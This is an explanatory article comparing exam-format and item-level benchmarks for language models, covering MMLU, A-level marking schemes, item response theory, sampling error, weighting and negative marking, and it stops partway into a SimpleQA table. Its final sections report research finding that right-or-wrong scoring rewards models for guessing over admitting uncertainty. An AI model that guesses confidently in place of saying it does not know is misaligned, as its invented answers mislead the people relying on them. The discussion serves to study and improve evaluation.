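# Testing AI on whole human exams and on separate questions: what each measures

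## What separates a whole exam from a set of questions?

A benchmark is a standard test for comparing AI models. Most benchmarks for language models, the systems behind chatbots, are large pools of separate questions. Researchers put the questions to a model one at a time, mark each answer right or wrong, and report the share it got right. This is an item-level benchmark, where an item is a question or a part of a question that earns its own marks. In an exam-format benchmark, researchers instead give a model an exam that people sit, and keep some or all of the syllabus behind the questions, the conditions of the sitting, the weighted marks, and the comparison with other candidates. The two kinds of benchmark can use the same questions, since many item-level benchmarks take theirs from old exams.

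An early attempt at a whole exam was the Todai Robot project, which the National Institute of Informatics in Tokyo started in 2011. Todai is the Japanese short form for the University of Tokyo, and the project, led by the mathematician Noriko Arai, aimed to build a program that could pass that university's entrance exam. The program took mock papers that Japanese test companies write for real applicants, so the team could report how it ranked among them. By 2016 it scored above the average applicant but well short of the University of Tokyo's standard, and the team gave up on passing its exam.

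Exams were in the news again in March 2023, when OpenAI published its technical report on GPT-4. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) describes the report's table of GPT-4's results on academic and professional tests, including the American admission tests SAT, GRE and LSAT, alongside human score distributions. In the most quoted result, GPT-4 scored near the top tenth of candidates on a bar exam. Meta and Anthropic included similar tables in their reports on Llama 3 and Claude 3. By then, item-level benchmarks were the normal way to test language models.

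### How an item-level benchmark works

The best-known example is MMLU, introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020). It has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, of which 14,079 form the test itself. Students collected the questions from free online sources, including practice material for the GRE and the US Medical Licensing Examination. For each test question, the model receives a line naming the subject, up to five solved examples, the question with its options A to D, and the word "Answer:". Hendrycks and colleagues took the letter to which the model gave the highest probability as its answer, then averaged the scores over all the questions. The model answers each question separately and doesn't have to show its working.

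The largest version of GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 on a test where blind guessing scores 25%. Leading models now score above 90%, so the test no longer distinguishes well between them.

This design is cheap, anyone can repeat it, and the marking leaves no room for dispute. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that every subject has at least 100 test questions, which is longer than most exams for people. But nobody decided how much each subject should count. The weights depended on how many questions the students could find. Sühr and colleagues count 1,763 law questions in MMLU and 303 in chemistry, so a simple average across all questions gives law almost six times the weight of chemistry.

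### The life of one exam paper

Pupils in England take A-level exams at about 18, mostly to get into university. Candidates for AQA, one of the boards that set these exams, sat Paper 1 in mathematics on 3 June 2026.

The paper was written from a syllabus. AQA's *Specification at a glance* lists nine areas that Paper 1 may draw on, from proof and algebra to integration and numerical methods. A test blueprint fixes how many marks each part of the syllabus and each type of skill receives. According to AQA's *Scheme of assessment*, about half the marks on each mathematics paper go to standard techniques, a quarter to reasoning and communication, and a quarter to solving problems. A single paper only samples the syllabus. AQA's *Creating question papers* describes the board's ten-step procedure, in which the blueprint check is meant to ensure that papers cover every area of the syllabus "over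 time", that is, across several years.

A lead writer drafts the questions and the rules for marking them. A reviser then checks the difficulty and the fit with the blueprint, and a scrutineer sits the paper as a candidate would. The process is slow and secret. The first drafts for summer 2022 date from September 2020, according to Gilbertson (2022) in *Making up an exam*. According to the boards' joint body, JCQ (2019), about five question setters know what is in a given paper, and they sign confidentiality agreements.

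AQA's *A-level Mathematics Paper 1* (2026) gave candidates two hours for 18 compulsory questions worth 100 marks, with a calculator and a booklet of formulae. The first four questions, worth five marks in total, would fit into MMLU unchanged because candidates tick or circle one of four options. Written questions follow, and according to the cover, candidates may lose marks for method if they leave out their working.

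Question 13 shows how many marks depend on that working. Part (b)(i), worth six marks, asks candidates to find the lowest cost of edging a flowerbed at £12.75 a metre and to justify the result fully. The flowerbed is a rectangle with a semicircle attached, and its area is 100 square metres. AQA's *A-level Mathematics Paper 1 Mark scheme* (2026) gives one mark for the correct cost, £521.23. The other five are for explaining that the minimum occurs where the derivative is zero, differentiating (one mark for method, one for accuracy), solving for the length, and showing that the result is a minimum. AQA also tags each mark with a skill, and these six include two for technique, two for reasoning and two for problem solving.

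A candidate who gets one term of the derivative wrong can lose both accuracy marks and still score four out of six, because examiners credit later steps that follow correctly from an earlier mistake. A benchmark that checks only the final figure would give the same answer zero. Examiners also apply this principle across the parts of a question. In question 10, on a population of newts, candidates read a gradient off a graph, then use it to calculate the yearly growth factor. Someone who misreads the graph loses that mark but can still earn the next one for method.

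Examiners finish the mark scheme only after candidates have sat the exam. At the exam board Cambridge OCR, senior examiners read a sample of candidates' answers before finishing it. At AQA, another board, examiners meet to agree on how to treat valid answers that nobody had foreseen. According to AQA's *How exams work*, senior examiners also review samples from every marker during the marking and take the scripts away from anyone who is marking incorrectly.

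Paper 1 has no grade of its own. AQA adds the mark to those from two other papers and sets the grade boundaries on the total out of 300. It also publishes boundaries for single papers, but AQA's *Grade boundaries* (2024) labels them as illustrative only. The boundaries change from year to year because papers vary slightly in difficulty, according to AQA's *Making the grades*. To set them, senior examiners compare scripts near the boundary with scripts from the previous year and look at statistics on the candidates. *Summer 2026 data exchange procedures in England*, from the exams regulator Ofqual, bases a prediction for mathematics on how 18-year-olds did at A-level in 2023, given their results at 16. A grade in 2026 therefore depends partly on how people did on other papers three years earlier. A model that takes only Paper 1 gets a mark out of 100 but no official grade.

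### Four groups of differences

The features of the A-level paper that MMLU lacks fall into four groups: the choice of questions, the conditions for answering them, the marking, and the people whose scores are used for comparison. A researcher who wants to restore a missing feature needs a different method for each group.

| | A-level Paper 1 | MMLU | What it takes to add the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
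| Which questions | A sample from a syllabus, with planned shares of marks | Practice questions from the web, in unequal numbers per subject | New weights on logged answers, if the pool covers the syllabus |
| Under what conditions | An unseen paper, two hours, one booklet | One question at a time, no clock, questions already online | A new run |
| How answers are marked | Marks for method, reasoning, explanation and accuracy | The right letter or nothing | New marking, if the log holds the working; otherwise a new run |
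| With whom the score is compared | Candidates from the same and earlier years | A few human figures, some of them estimates | Data on people |

Some of these features affect only how answers are scored. A researcher who has logged a model's answer to each question can give chemistry the same weight as law, or require at least 40% in every section to pass, without running the model again.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models through Multidimensional Item Response Theory*, Taschetto and Fileto went beyond simple weights and scored models with the statistical rule that the Brazilian authorities use for human candidates on ENEM, the national university entrance exam. They ran ten models in 54 configurations on 358 ENEM questions and logged all 19,332 answers as right or wrong. DeepSeek R1 answered slightly more questions correctly than GPT-4o, 75.4% against 74.9%, but the official rule, applied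 to the same answers, gave GPT-4o the higher estimated ability, 1.73 against 1.27.

Other features need a re-run because they change the answers. Nobody can work out from a log what a model would have written with half the time. The form of the input also changes the answers, so Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *LiveK12Bench*, had to run their models again to see how they handled pictures of whole exam pages. Secrecy is another such feature, but it is temporary. The June 2026 paper was unseen until candidates opened it. Copies of the paper and the mark scheme then went online, where they can end up in the training data of later models. This is called contamination, and the only sure way to avoid it is to test the model on a newer paper.

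Examiners can mark answers to separate questions for method, even years later, but only if the researcher asked for full solutions and saved them. An MMLU log that contains only answer letters shows no method to reward, however good the mark scheme is.

Comparing the model with people is a separate problem because it requires human results, which rescoring or rerunning the model won't provide. Hendrycks and colleagues found that online workers without special training scored 34.5% on MMLU. For experts, they estimated 89.8%, using the 95th percentile of real candidates on the source exams where they had that figure and "an educated guess" where they didn't. That estimate is rough compared with an exam board's record of everyone who sat the paper. AQA's *Exam results statistics* (2026), for instance, gives the number of candidates in each subject and the percentage who reached each grade.

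### Exams in name only

Despite its name, Humanity's Last Exam is a pool of 2,500 separate questions. Its makers, the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and contributors (2026), explain in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* how they chose the questions. Specialists from around the world submitted questions, and the makers tested each one on several leading models and rejected it if the models could answer it. More than 70,000 attempts left about 13,000 questions, which human reviewers cut down to a final set that is 41% mathematics. This is nearly the opposite of how an exam board chooses questions, since a board keeps an easy topic if it is in the syllabus.

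Another language model, o3-mini, compares each final answer with the answer key, and every question counts the same. The makers also ask each model how confident it is and report its calibration error, the gap between that confidence and its accuracy. The calibration error does not affect the main score. As *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* notes, a model that admits it does not know gets no more credit than one that invents an answer. There is no syllabus, time limit or pass mark. The closest thing to a sealed exam paper is a private set of questions, which the makers hold back to check whether models have merely learned the public ones.

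The selection also affects how to read the scores. GPT-4o got 2.7%, and the makers say such low scores are partly by design. Texas A&M University's *Don't Panic* reports that the strongest models of early 2026 got about 40% to 50%, a large improvement on questions that defeated earlier models. This improvement can't be expressed in grades, because nobody has set a grade boundary for this pool.

The name "exam" fits *Classroom Final Exam* better, but it is also a pool of questions. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gathered 449 problems from university homework, quizzes and exams that instructors had used repeatedly with real classes. More than 60% are in physics or mathematics. They left out multiple-choice questions, trivial ones and any without a checkable answer, so the result is a selection from many courses rather than one instructor's final.

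For its scoring, human experts listed the quantities that a correct answer to each problem must contain, and a judge model checks each value in the response. The stricter of the two scores counts a problem only if every value is right, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview reached 59.7% on it. The other gives credit for the share of values that are right, which raises the same model's result to 66.0%. The two scores are different ways of marking the same responses. Even the second is far from a mark scheme, because it gives partial credit for results and never for steps. If the flowerbed problem were in the pool with the cost as its one listed value, a wrong cost would earn zero on both scores, even if the calculus was good.

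Gao and colleagues did impose one exam-like limit by capping the reasoning of models that think at length before answering at 16,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The cap applies to each problem separately, so a model cannot use tokens left over from an easy problem on a hard one, whereas a candidate with two hours can divide the time freely. The cap may also have changed what the models wrote, so only a new run could show how it affected their scores.

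### What a score is supposed to measure

Whether any of these features is worth the trouble depends on what people want to conclude from the score. A driving test illustrates three terms from educational measurement that help explain this. An examiner can't directly observe whether a learner is a safe driver, so he watches her drive for half an hour and infers it. The ability he is trying to infer is the construct. Reliability is how little the result would change with a different route, examiner or day. Validity is how well the evidence supports the conclusion people draw from it, in this case that she can safely drive alone.

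Validity is a property of the conclusion drawn from a test, not of the test itself. A written exam with a thousand questions on road signs would be extremely reliable. A high score would support the conclusion that a learner driver knows her signs, but an insurer could infer almost nothing from it about how she joins a motorway.

MMLU is a little like that written paper. It has 14,079 questions, so luck in the choice of questions matters far less than it does with 18, and its average is probably the more reliable of the two scores. But adding more questions of the same kind would not make it evidence about skills those questions leave out, such as writing a proof that another person can follow. A blueprint and marks for working help mainly with validity. The meetings at which examiners agree on the mark scheme help with reliability, because the score then depends less on who marks the script.

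Sühr and colleagues doubt that human exams are valid for models without new evidence that the scores reflect the same ability as they do in people. They argue that test makers choose and calibrate their questions on a particular population of people, which doesn't include models. Their argument is strongest for their worked example, a personality questionnaire, because the trait itself may not exist in a model. It has less force in mathematics, where a model that writes a complete and justified solution to the flowerbed problem has solved it. But we would still need evidence to conclude from the model's mark that it can do everything expected of a person with the same mark.

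Item response theory is a family of statistical models that spell out the link between ability and answers. The version behind ENEM gives the probability P that a test-taker answers an item correctly as

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(ability − b)))

Here b is the item's difficulty, on the same scale as ability. Zero on that scale is usually the average ability of a reference group of people, and one unit is one standard deviation. c is the chance that someone with very little ability gets the item right by guessing, about 0.25 with four options. a is the item's discrimination, or how sharply the probability of a correct answer rises as ability passes b.

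If an item has b = 1, c = 0.25 and a = 1, a test-taker of average ability (0) has a 45% chance of answering correctly, and one of ability 2 has an 80% chance. If a is 2 instead, the chances are 34% and 91%, so a correct answer is stronger evidence of high ability. Taschetto and Fileto define b as the ability that gives a 50% chance of success, but this is exact only when c is zero. In this example, someone whose ability equals b has a 62.5% chance because they may guess correctly.

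The Rasch model is the simplest member of the family. It drops guessing, treats all items as equally discriminating, and keeps only the difficulty b:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − b)))

If everyone answers the same items, the Rasch estimate of ability depends only on how many answers were right, so it ranks test-takers exactly as plain accuracy does. With all three parameters, the estimate also depends on which answers were right, which is how GPT-4o could overtake DeepSeek R1 on the Brazilian exam.

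The Brazilian authorities estimate a candidate's ability by calculating how probable their whole pattern of right and wrong answers would be at each level of ability. They then average the levels, giving more weight to those that make the pattern probable and to those that are common among people. The calculation multiplies the probabilities for the separate items, which is valid only if, at a given level of ability, success on one item does not affect success on another. Separate multiple-choice questions nearly meet that condition, but the newt question does not, because each part uses the answer to the one before.

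The values of a, b and c come from human candidates' answers. When Taschetto and Fileto place a model on the ENEM scale, they assume that each question is as hard for the model as it is for Brazilian school-leavers.

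## Does following a syllabus give a better sample of questions?

When a university admits a candidate who got 90% on an exam paper, it assumes that she would do about as well on the parts of the syllabus that didn't come up. This is reasonable only if the questions were a fair sample of the syllabus. Researchers make the same assumption when they treat a model's benchmark score as a measure of its ability in mathematics or law, but they often have no syllabus to check the questions against.

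A test has content validity if its content represents all the important aspects of what it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition in its review of 445 benchmarks for language models. A school mathematics test with no geometry has poor content validity, however good its algebra questions are. Exam boards try to avoid such gaps by agreeing on a blueprint before they write questions. This is similar to stratified sampling, in which statisticians split a population into groups and draw a fixed number from each so that no group is left out by chance. But statisticians draw at random within each group, while question writers choose what to ask and may favour some topics.

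Many benchmark builders use whatever questions are readily available. Bean and colleagues found that 12.3% of the benchmarks relied entirely on this kind of convenience sampling, and another 27.0% relied on it in part. Only 17.1% used random or stratified sampling for any of their questions. More than half defined a field and deliberately picked questions within it for at least part of the benchmark, which is closer to what an exam board does.

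An exam based on a syllabus for people can still leave gaps when it is used to test a model. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that students sit without calculators. The setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a high score is poor evidence that a model can handle large numbers. Exams also don't normally ask the same question in several wordings, although a small change of wording can change a model's answer.

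### How much of a syllabus fits on one paper

The obvious objection to exams is that they are short. *CK12* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2024) makes this objection to several Chinese benchmarks built from exam papers. The team, from the Chinese education company TAL, built its own benchmark from a map of the school curriculum. The map divides nine subjects into 584 topics and 1,989 narrower "knowledge points", an average of 221 per subject. The benchmark has 39,452 questions from TAL's question bank, with at least ten for each knowledge point. An exam with 18 questions, like the A-level paper in the previous section, could test only a small part of such a map.

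This is a good objection to a single exam paper, but a weaker one to the benchmarks it was aimed at, because those combine many papers. An exam board that aims to cover its syllabus over several years will produce papers that together cover most of it. The company's own question bank includes questions from school exams.

Covering every point also doesn't settle how much each should count. Mathematics makes up 27.4% of the CK12 questions and chemistry 8.0%. These shares depend on how many points each subject has on the map and which types of question the bank holds for them, not on a judgement that mathematics matters three times as much. But researchers can use the labels to choose other weights later. *K-12EduBench* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues) labels a smaller pool in the same way, with 3,259 questions on 701 knowledge points. That is fewer than five questions per point on average, enough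 to compare broad areas but too few to judge a model on any one point.

### How far luck can move a score

If a test consists of n questions drawn at random from a much larger set, and a model gets a share p of them right, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. If we drew many such tests and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the share that the model would get right on the whole set. For a model that scores 90%, the formula gives these intervals:

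| Number of questions | A test of about this length | 95% interval, either side of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | One of the four sections of ENEM, the Brazilian entrance exam | 8.8 points |
| 180 | All of ENEM | 4.4 points |
| 14,000 | MMLU | 0.5 points |

Halving the error takes four times as many questions. On 45 questions, a model that scores 90% could easily be no better than one that scores 85%. The formula is only approximate for a short test with a high score, because scores can't exceed 100%. A more accurate method, the Wilson interval, gives a range of roughly 78% to 96% for a score of 90% on 45 questions.

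The assumption that the questions are separate does not hold for real exams. A candidate who misunderstands the start of a long question tends to lose marks throughout it, so results on its parts are correlated. If the 45 questions are parts of nine longer ones, with five parts each, and the correlation between parts of the same question is 0.25, the error grows by a factor of √2, from 8.8 points to 12.4.

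Partial credit, by contrast, narrows the interval, because marks between zero and one vary less than zeros and ones do. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 88.4% on 615 questions, with a 95% interval from 87.1% to 89.7%. That is 1.3 points either way, about half of the 2.5 points that the formula gives for answers marked right or wrong. On the same benchmark's stricter score, which counts only complete answers, GPT-5.4 got 47.6%, with an interval from 43.9% to 51.4%, close to what the formula gives.

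Stratified sampling reduces the error too, though often not by much. If an exam board takes a fixed number of questions from each area, the paper can't contain too many from the model's best area by chance. Luck still affects which questions come up within an area. In the formula, the average of p(1 − p) across the areas replaces the overall p(1 − p). Suppose a syllabus has three equal areas and a model would score 100%, 95% and 75% in them, an average of 90%. With 45 questions, stratification cuts the error from 8.8 points to 8.2. It helps more if the model's scores vary more between areas. If the model would score 100% in four of five equal areas and 50% in the fifth, the error falls to 6.5 points.

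Averaging several runs on the same questions reduces a different kind of luck, which arises because models choose their words partly at random. The same model may get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. If it had a 90% chance of getting each question right, averaging five runs would cut the error on 45 questions from 8.8 points to 3.9. If it always got the same 90% of possible questions right and always failed the rest, five runs would be no better than one, because the only luck would be in which questions the examiner picked. Most models are somewhere between these two cases.

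A large pool of questions gives a more precise score than any exam paper, but that score can be wrong if the pool weights topics differently from the syllabus. Suppose a syllabus gives equal weight to two halves, and a model would score 98% on the first and 82% on the second, so its overall score should be 90%. If four fifths of a 14,000-question pool come from the first half, the model will score about 94.8%, with a margin of error of only 0.4 points.

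If the questions have topic labels, giving the two halves equal weight brings the score back to 90%, with an error of about 0.7 points. Reweighting can't help with a topic that has no questions in the pool. A blueprint is still useful in that case because it lists the topics that should be covered, so people can see which are missing.

### Cutting up the Greek exams

*Pass or Fail?* (Kyriazi, Kasoura and Prokopidis, 2026) turns real exams into two benchmarks. Prot-Ex has 1,766 entries from the entrance exams for Greece's Model and Experimental schools. Pan-Ex has 1,540 entries in ten subjects from the Panhellenic exams, which decide who gets into university. Each entry holds a question, any passage that goes with it, the answer and the number of marks. The benchmarks leave out the exams' pictures, which the researchers replaced with written descriptions so that text-only models could take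 part.

The essays in the Greek language exams were left out because no official answers exist. Writing an essay is part of what those exams are meant to test, so the remaining questions cover less than the original papers did. Some Prot-Ex papers also lack solutions, and all the files for 2015 were missing or corrupted. Because of these gaps, it isn't possible to reconstruct every paper from the entries.

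The results are separate percentages for three formats: closed questions such as multiple choice, structured questions that need a word or short phrase, and open questions. On the public part of Pan-Ex, the model Qwen3-32B scored 66.1% on closed questions, 23.9% on structured questions and 75.5% on open questions. The split is useful for finding weaknesses, but it doesn't give a mark for any exam paper. The three figures also aren't on the same scale, because a program checks the first two formats against the correct answer and a language model grades the third. Despite the research paper's title, the results don't show whether any model passed.

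Kyriazi and colleagues recorded how many marks each question was worth but don't seem to have used them in the scores. The grading model gives each open answer 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The public part of Pan-Ex has 73 open physics questions, and KriKri-8B, a model adapted to Greek, scored 51.37%, which is 37.5 out of 73. The other three models' physics scores correspond to 15.5, 51.5 and 54.5 out of 73. We would expect these totals if every question counted the same, whether it was worth two marks or ten.

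The same thing happens between subjects. KriKri's overall score on open questions, 59.33%, is the average of its subject scores weighted by the number of questions. Latin has 149 open questions and Greek language has 42, so Latin counts three and a half times as much. As with law and chemistry in MMLU, nobody chose that ratio, and no candidate sits all ten subjects. The data include the marks, so other researchers could restore the exam's weights for the questions kept in the dataset, but not for the essays.

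### A new paper every year

An exam board uses each sample of questions once and then writes another. This prevents cheating by people and limits contamination when models are tested. GAOKAO-Eval, which uses China's university entrance exam, relied on this by testing models released before the exam took place, and Wang and colleagues keep adding new exam papers to LiveK12Bench.

Each year, models are more likely to have seen the questions in a fixed pool. Its builders can keep some questions private, as Humanity's Last Exam does, or disguise them. For CK12, You et al. shuffled the answer options and added wrong ones from other questions in the same subject. Remembering that the answer was C is then less useful, but a model that remembers the answer itself can still find it in the list.

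The Greek benchmarks provide a small test of whether old exam papers inflate models' scores. Kyriazi and colleagues kept the 2019 papers out of the public version of Prot-Ex and the 2026 papers out of Pan-Ex, then ran the models on them separately. The 2019 papers are weak evidence because they supplied only eight open questions. They had also been on a government website for years, so withholding the researchers' copy doesn't make them new to any model. The 2026 papers are a better test because they have 222 entries and at least three of the four models date from 2024 or 2025.

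The models' scores on open questions hardly changed in 2026. If the models had done well on the earlier papers from memory, their scores should have dropped.

| Model | Open, 2020–2025 | Open, 2026 | Closed, 2020–2025 | Closed, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KriKri-8B | 59.3% | 57.3% | 56.7% | 72.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.8% | 31.1% | 49.5% | 57.4% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 74.0% | 73.0% | 72.5% | 80.9% |
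| Qwen3-32B | 75.5% | 75.1% | 66.1% | 79.4% |

On closed questions, all four models scored 8 to 15 points higher on the new papers. There were only 68 of these questions, so an error of about 10 points either way is normal, and an easy batch would raise all four scores together. There is no sign in the table that memory had inflated the earlier scores, but we can't rule it out. An easier paper in 2026 could have hidden a drop, and the benchmark has no grade boundaries to correct for differences in difficulty.

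Even a paper that nobody has seen contains familiar types of question, because the syllabus stays the same for years and there are only so many ways to test it. The flowerbed question in the A-level paper is an old type of minimum-cost problem. Candidates practise such problems on past papers, and a model may have seen thousands of them in training. A new paper prevents test-takers from recalling the answer, but it doesn't show whether they could have found the method without having seen it before.

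*The Lazy Student's Dream* (Puthumanaillam, Bretl and Ornik, 2025) describes an extreme case, in which ChatGPT took a control systems course at the University of Illinois. One part of the final exam consisted of new variants of the homework problems, which a computer generated and marked. The written part was mostly midterm problems with small changes. ChatGPT scored 97.4% on the first part and 86.5% on the written part, compared with 89.8% on the midterms. Giving it the midterm solutions during the final made almost no difference, even though they were nearly identical worked examples. This doesn't show how much similar problems in its training data helped, because any such help was already included in the 86.5%.

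### From one paper to a whole degree

A researcher can also sample courses from a whole programme of study, as an exam board samples topics from a syllabus. Borges, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) did this in *Could ChatGPT get an engineering degree?*, collecting 5,579 questions in English and French from the exams, assignments and exercises of 50 courses at EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne. The sample included between 33% and 66% of the required courses in each of nine programmes. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 answered every question in eight ways, such as directly, after reasoning step by step, or after criticising a first attempt. Each model's score for a question was its most common result across the eight attempts.

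GPT-4 got 65.8% right on this measure and GPT-3.5 got 52.2%. At least one of GPT-4's eight attempts was correct for 85.1% of the questions, so a student who could recognise a right answer could get roughly that score by using GPT-4.

These averages could have come from any item-level benchmark. The programmes added a different kind of result, the share of courses that GPT-4 would pass:

| Programme | Pass mark 50% | Pass mark 60% | Pass mark 70% |
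|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering, first year | 80.0% | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| Physics, bachelor's | 100.0% | 55.6% | 33.3% |
| Computer science, master's | 100.0% | 83.3% | 50.0% |
| Life science, online | 85.7% | 71.4% | 57.1% |

If a degree requires students to pass every required course, failing one is enough to stop them from graduating, and an overall score of 65.8% doesn't show whether the model failed any. With a pass mark of 50%, GPT-4 passed every physics course in the sample but failed a fifth of the first-year engineering courses. The table also shows that the results depend heavily on the pass mark. At 70%, the model passed only a third of the physics courses.

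The samples of courses were small, though. The engineering figures are consistent with a sample of only five courses, in which case a single course would change the result by 20 points. Many courses also belong to more than one programme, so the results for the nine programmes aren't independent.

The plan determined which courses to include, but not which questions to use from each one. Borges and colleagues used whatever questions the teachers had supplied, and they point out that a course might base 90% of its grade on the exam while their questions were an even mix of exam and homework. They left out projects, laboratory work, and questions that depended on pictures. About 57% of the material they collected was not included in the dataset. A "pass" in the table therefore means that GPT-4 got enough of the remaining text questions right.

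The numbers are now out of date, and so is much of the evidence that models do worse as courses get harder. BBC's *AI can beat university students, study suggests* describes a blind study in which researchers submitted AI answers for modules in all three years of a degree. The AI scored higher than students in the first two years and lower in the third. But in August 2026, a committee at MIT reported that AI can credibly do almost any undergraduate assignment (Constantin, 2026, *MIT report says AI can complete almost any undergraduate assignment it sets*).

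Walker, Kalaydzhieva and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI performance in core undergraduate mathematics*, came closer to a real student's year of exams. They used all eight complete papers that first-year mathematics students at a British university sat in 2025, with 33 long questions in total. The model behind ChatGPT at the time, a version of GPT-4o, answered each question five times. The researchers copied the answers by hand into 40 exam scripts and mixed them with the students' scripts, without the markers knowing when they began marking.

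The model averaged 71.1 out of 100, a first-class mark, and the 128 students who sat all eight papers averaged 69.1. But the model's marks varied much more between papers, from 53.8 in integration to 86.2 in multivariable calculus, while the students' averages ranged from 63.7 to 75.4. Testing the model on only one of those two papers would have led to a very different conclusion.

The model got a low mark in integration because it used theorems that students don't meet until their third year. The markers didn't accept them, because the questions were meant to test proofs from first-year material. So a syllabus limits what a candidate may assume, as well as which topics the questions cover. Someone marking the same answers as part of a general pool, with no course in mind, might well have accepted them. Walker and colleagues hadn't given the model any lecture notes or told it what the course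 covered, so the mark partly reflects missing instructions and is weaker evidence that the model couldn't do the mathematics.

Their repeated runs measure only how much the model's marks vary on the same questions. The standard deviation between runs was 3 to 7 points for a single paper and only 1.5 points for the average over all eight papers. Each paper had four or five questions, and next year's questions could change the marks by far more than 1.5 points.

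Even a full set of exams may cover only part of what a course is meant to teach. In the Illinois course, Puthumanaillam and colleagues had ChatGPT do the homework and the three programming projects as well as the exams. It beat the class average on exams, 89.7% to 84.8%, so a benchmark built from the exams alone would have put it ahead. But it scored well below the class on projects, 64.3% to 81.0%, and finished slightly below the class overall.

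More recent models do better on exams, but researchers still tend to leave projects out. Lepp and Kaimre (2026), in *Revisiting the Performance of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Introductory Object-Oriented Programming Assessments*, gave five AI systems the two tests and the final exam from a first-year programming course at the University of Tartu in Estonia. These carry nearly 64% of the course marks. All five systems scored above the student average. The researchers left out the two group projects, in which students have more creative freedom, because the grading was less consistent.

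## What does a weighted total show that average accuracy hides?

Suppose an exam paper has 20 short questions worth two marks each and four long problems worth 15 marks each, 100 marks in all. Two models take it:

| | Short questions right | Problems solved | Accuracy | Marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 of 20 | 1 of 4 | 87.5% | 55 |
| Model B | 16 of 20 | 4 of 4 | 83.3% | 92 |

Model A got 21 of the 24 questions right and Model B got 20, so A has the higher accuracy, but B scored 37 more marks. Accuracy is also a weighted total, but it weights every question equally, so a 15-mark problem counts the same as a two-mark question.

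The exact weights hardly affect the ranking in this example. A got four more short questions right than B but solved three fewer long problems, so B comes out ahead if a long problem is worth more than one and a third short questions. On this paper, it is worth seven and a half.

### What justifies the weights

Exam boards usually tie marks to the amount of work. The flowerbed question in the A-level paper is worth six marks because examiners look for six things in the answer. Candidates can also use marks to divide their time. That paper has 100 marks and lasts 120 minutes, so a 15-mark problem would get 18 minutes. Timing matters little for a model with no clock, but a long problem still gives it more chances to make a mistake, and solving it is evidence of more skills.

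Neither reason has much to do with difficulty. A two-mark question is still worth two marks even if almost nobody can answer it. The blueprint sets how much each topic counts, based on a judgement about what matters in the subject.

Nobody made such a judgement for MMLU, where law has almost six times as many questions as chemistry. A model that improves by 10 points in law gains about 1.25 points on the overall average, while the same improvement in chemistry adds about 0.2 points. Sühr and colleagues point out that it is odd to treat this average as a measure of general intelligence, because extra training on legal questions would then make a model more intelligent. Giving MMLU's 57 subjects equal weight would narrow the gap, but those weights would also be accidental, because the benchmark happens to split law into three subjects and chemistry into two.

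Weights can also determine how models rank when markers score several qualities of the same answer. In *Evaluation of Olympiad Reasoning for Large Language Models in the Chinese Contexts*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues scored models for correctness, logical coherence and originality of method, then combined the three scores. Claude 4 Opus scored 30 for correctness and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 35, but Claude scored eight points higher on each of the other two qualities and won overall, 33 to 32. With the same scores, Gemini would have won if correctness had made up more than about 62% of the total.

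It is better to choose the weights before anyone sees the results, because a company with a log of its model's answers could otherwise try different weights until its model came first. Exam boards set the weights in advance by printing the marks for each question on the paper.

### Totals and section minimums

A total lets a test-taker make up for weakness in one part with strength in another. With a pass mark of 50, Model A would pass even though it solved only one problem in four. An exam board can prevent this by also requiring a minimum mark in each section. If the short questions and the problems were separate sections with a minimum of 40% each, Model A would fail, because it earned 15 of the 60 marks for problems, or 25%.

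Minimum scores make sense when skill at one task can't replace skill at another. A doctor's excellent knowledge of anatomy doesn't make up for not knowing the right dose of a drug.

The disadvantage is that each section has fewer questions than the whole paper, so luck affects its score more. Suppose a test has four sections of 45 questions, and a model would get 45% of all possible questions right in every subject. If it needs 40% overall, it fails about 8% of the time. If it needs 40% in every section, it fails about 60% of the time, because a low score in any one section fails it.

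### Negative marking

In all these examples, a wrong answer scores the same as a blank. Some exams deduct marks for wrong answers. Suppose a test has 100 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Model C answers all of them and gets 64 right. Model D leaves 34 blank and gets 60 right and six wrong. C has the higher accuracy, but if the exam deducts a third of a mark for each wrong answer, C loses 12 marks and ends with 52, while D loses two and ends with 58.

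A third of a mark is the traditional penalty for four options because blind guessing then gains nothing on average: one guess in four earns a mark, and the other three cost a third each. More generally, if a wrong answer costs L marks, a test-taker whose chance of being right is p can expect p − (1 − p)L marks from answering and zero from a blank. Answering is worthwhile when

p > L / (1 + L)

If a wrong answer loses one mark, answering is worthwhile only when confidence is above 50%. The threshold rises to 75% for a penalty of three marks and 90% for a penalty of nine.

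With no penalty for wrong answers, the threshold is zero, so guessing is always better than abstaining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves this for right-or-wrong scoring, because "I don't know" always scores zero, while at least one possible answer has some chance of being right. Developers use benchmark scores to choose between models and training methods, so they tend to select models that guess. Some of those guesses are hallucinations, meaning plausible but false statements.

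Kalai and colleagues argue that such errors originate when a model first learns from text, and that scoring helps explain why later training doesn't get rid of them. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave some, but possibly less than for a fair answer with invented facts. By contrast, several human exams have penalized wrong answers or given partial credit for blanks, including India's JEE, NEET and GATE, the American AMC mathematics contests, and earlier versions of the SAT and GRE.

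OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, has a real example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score if a wrong answer costs one mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
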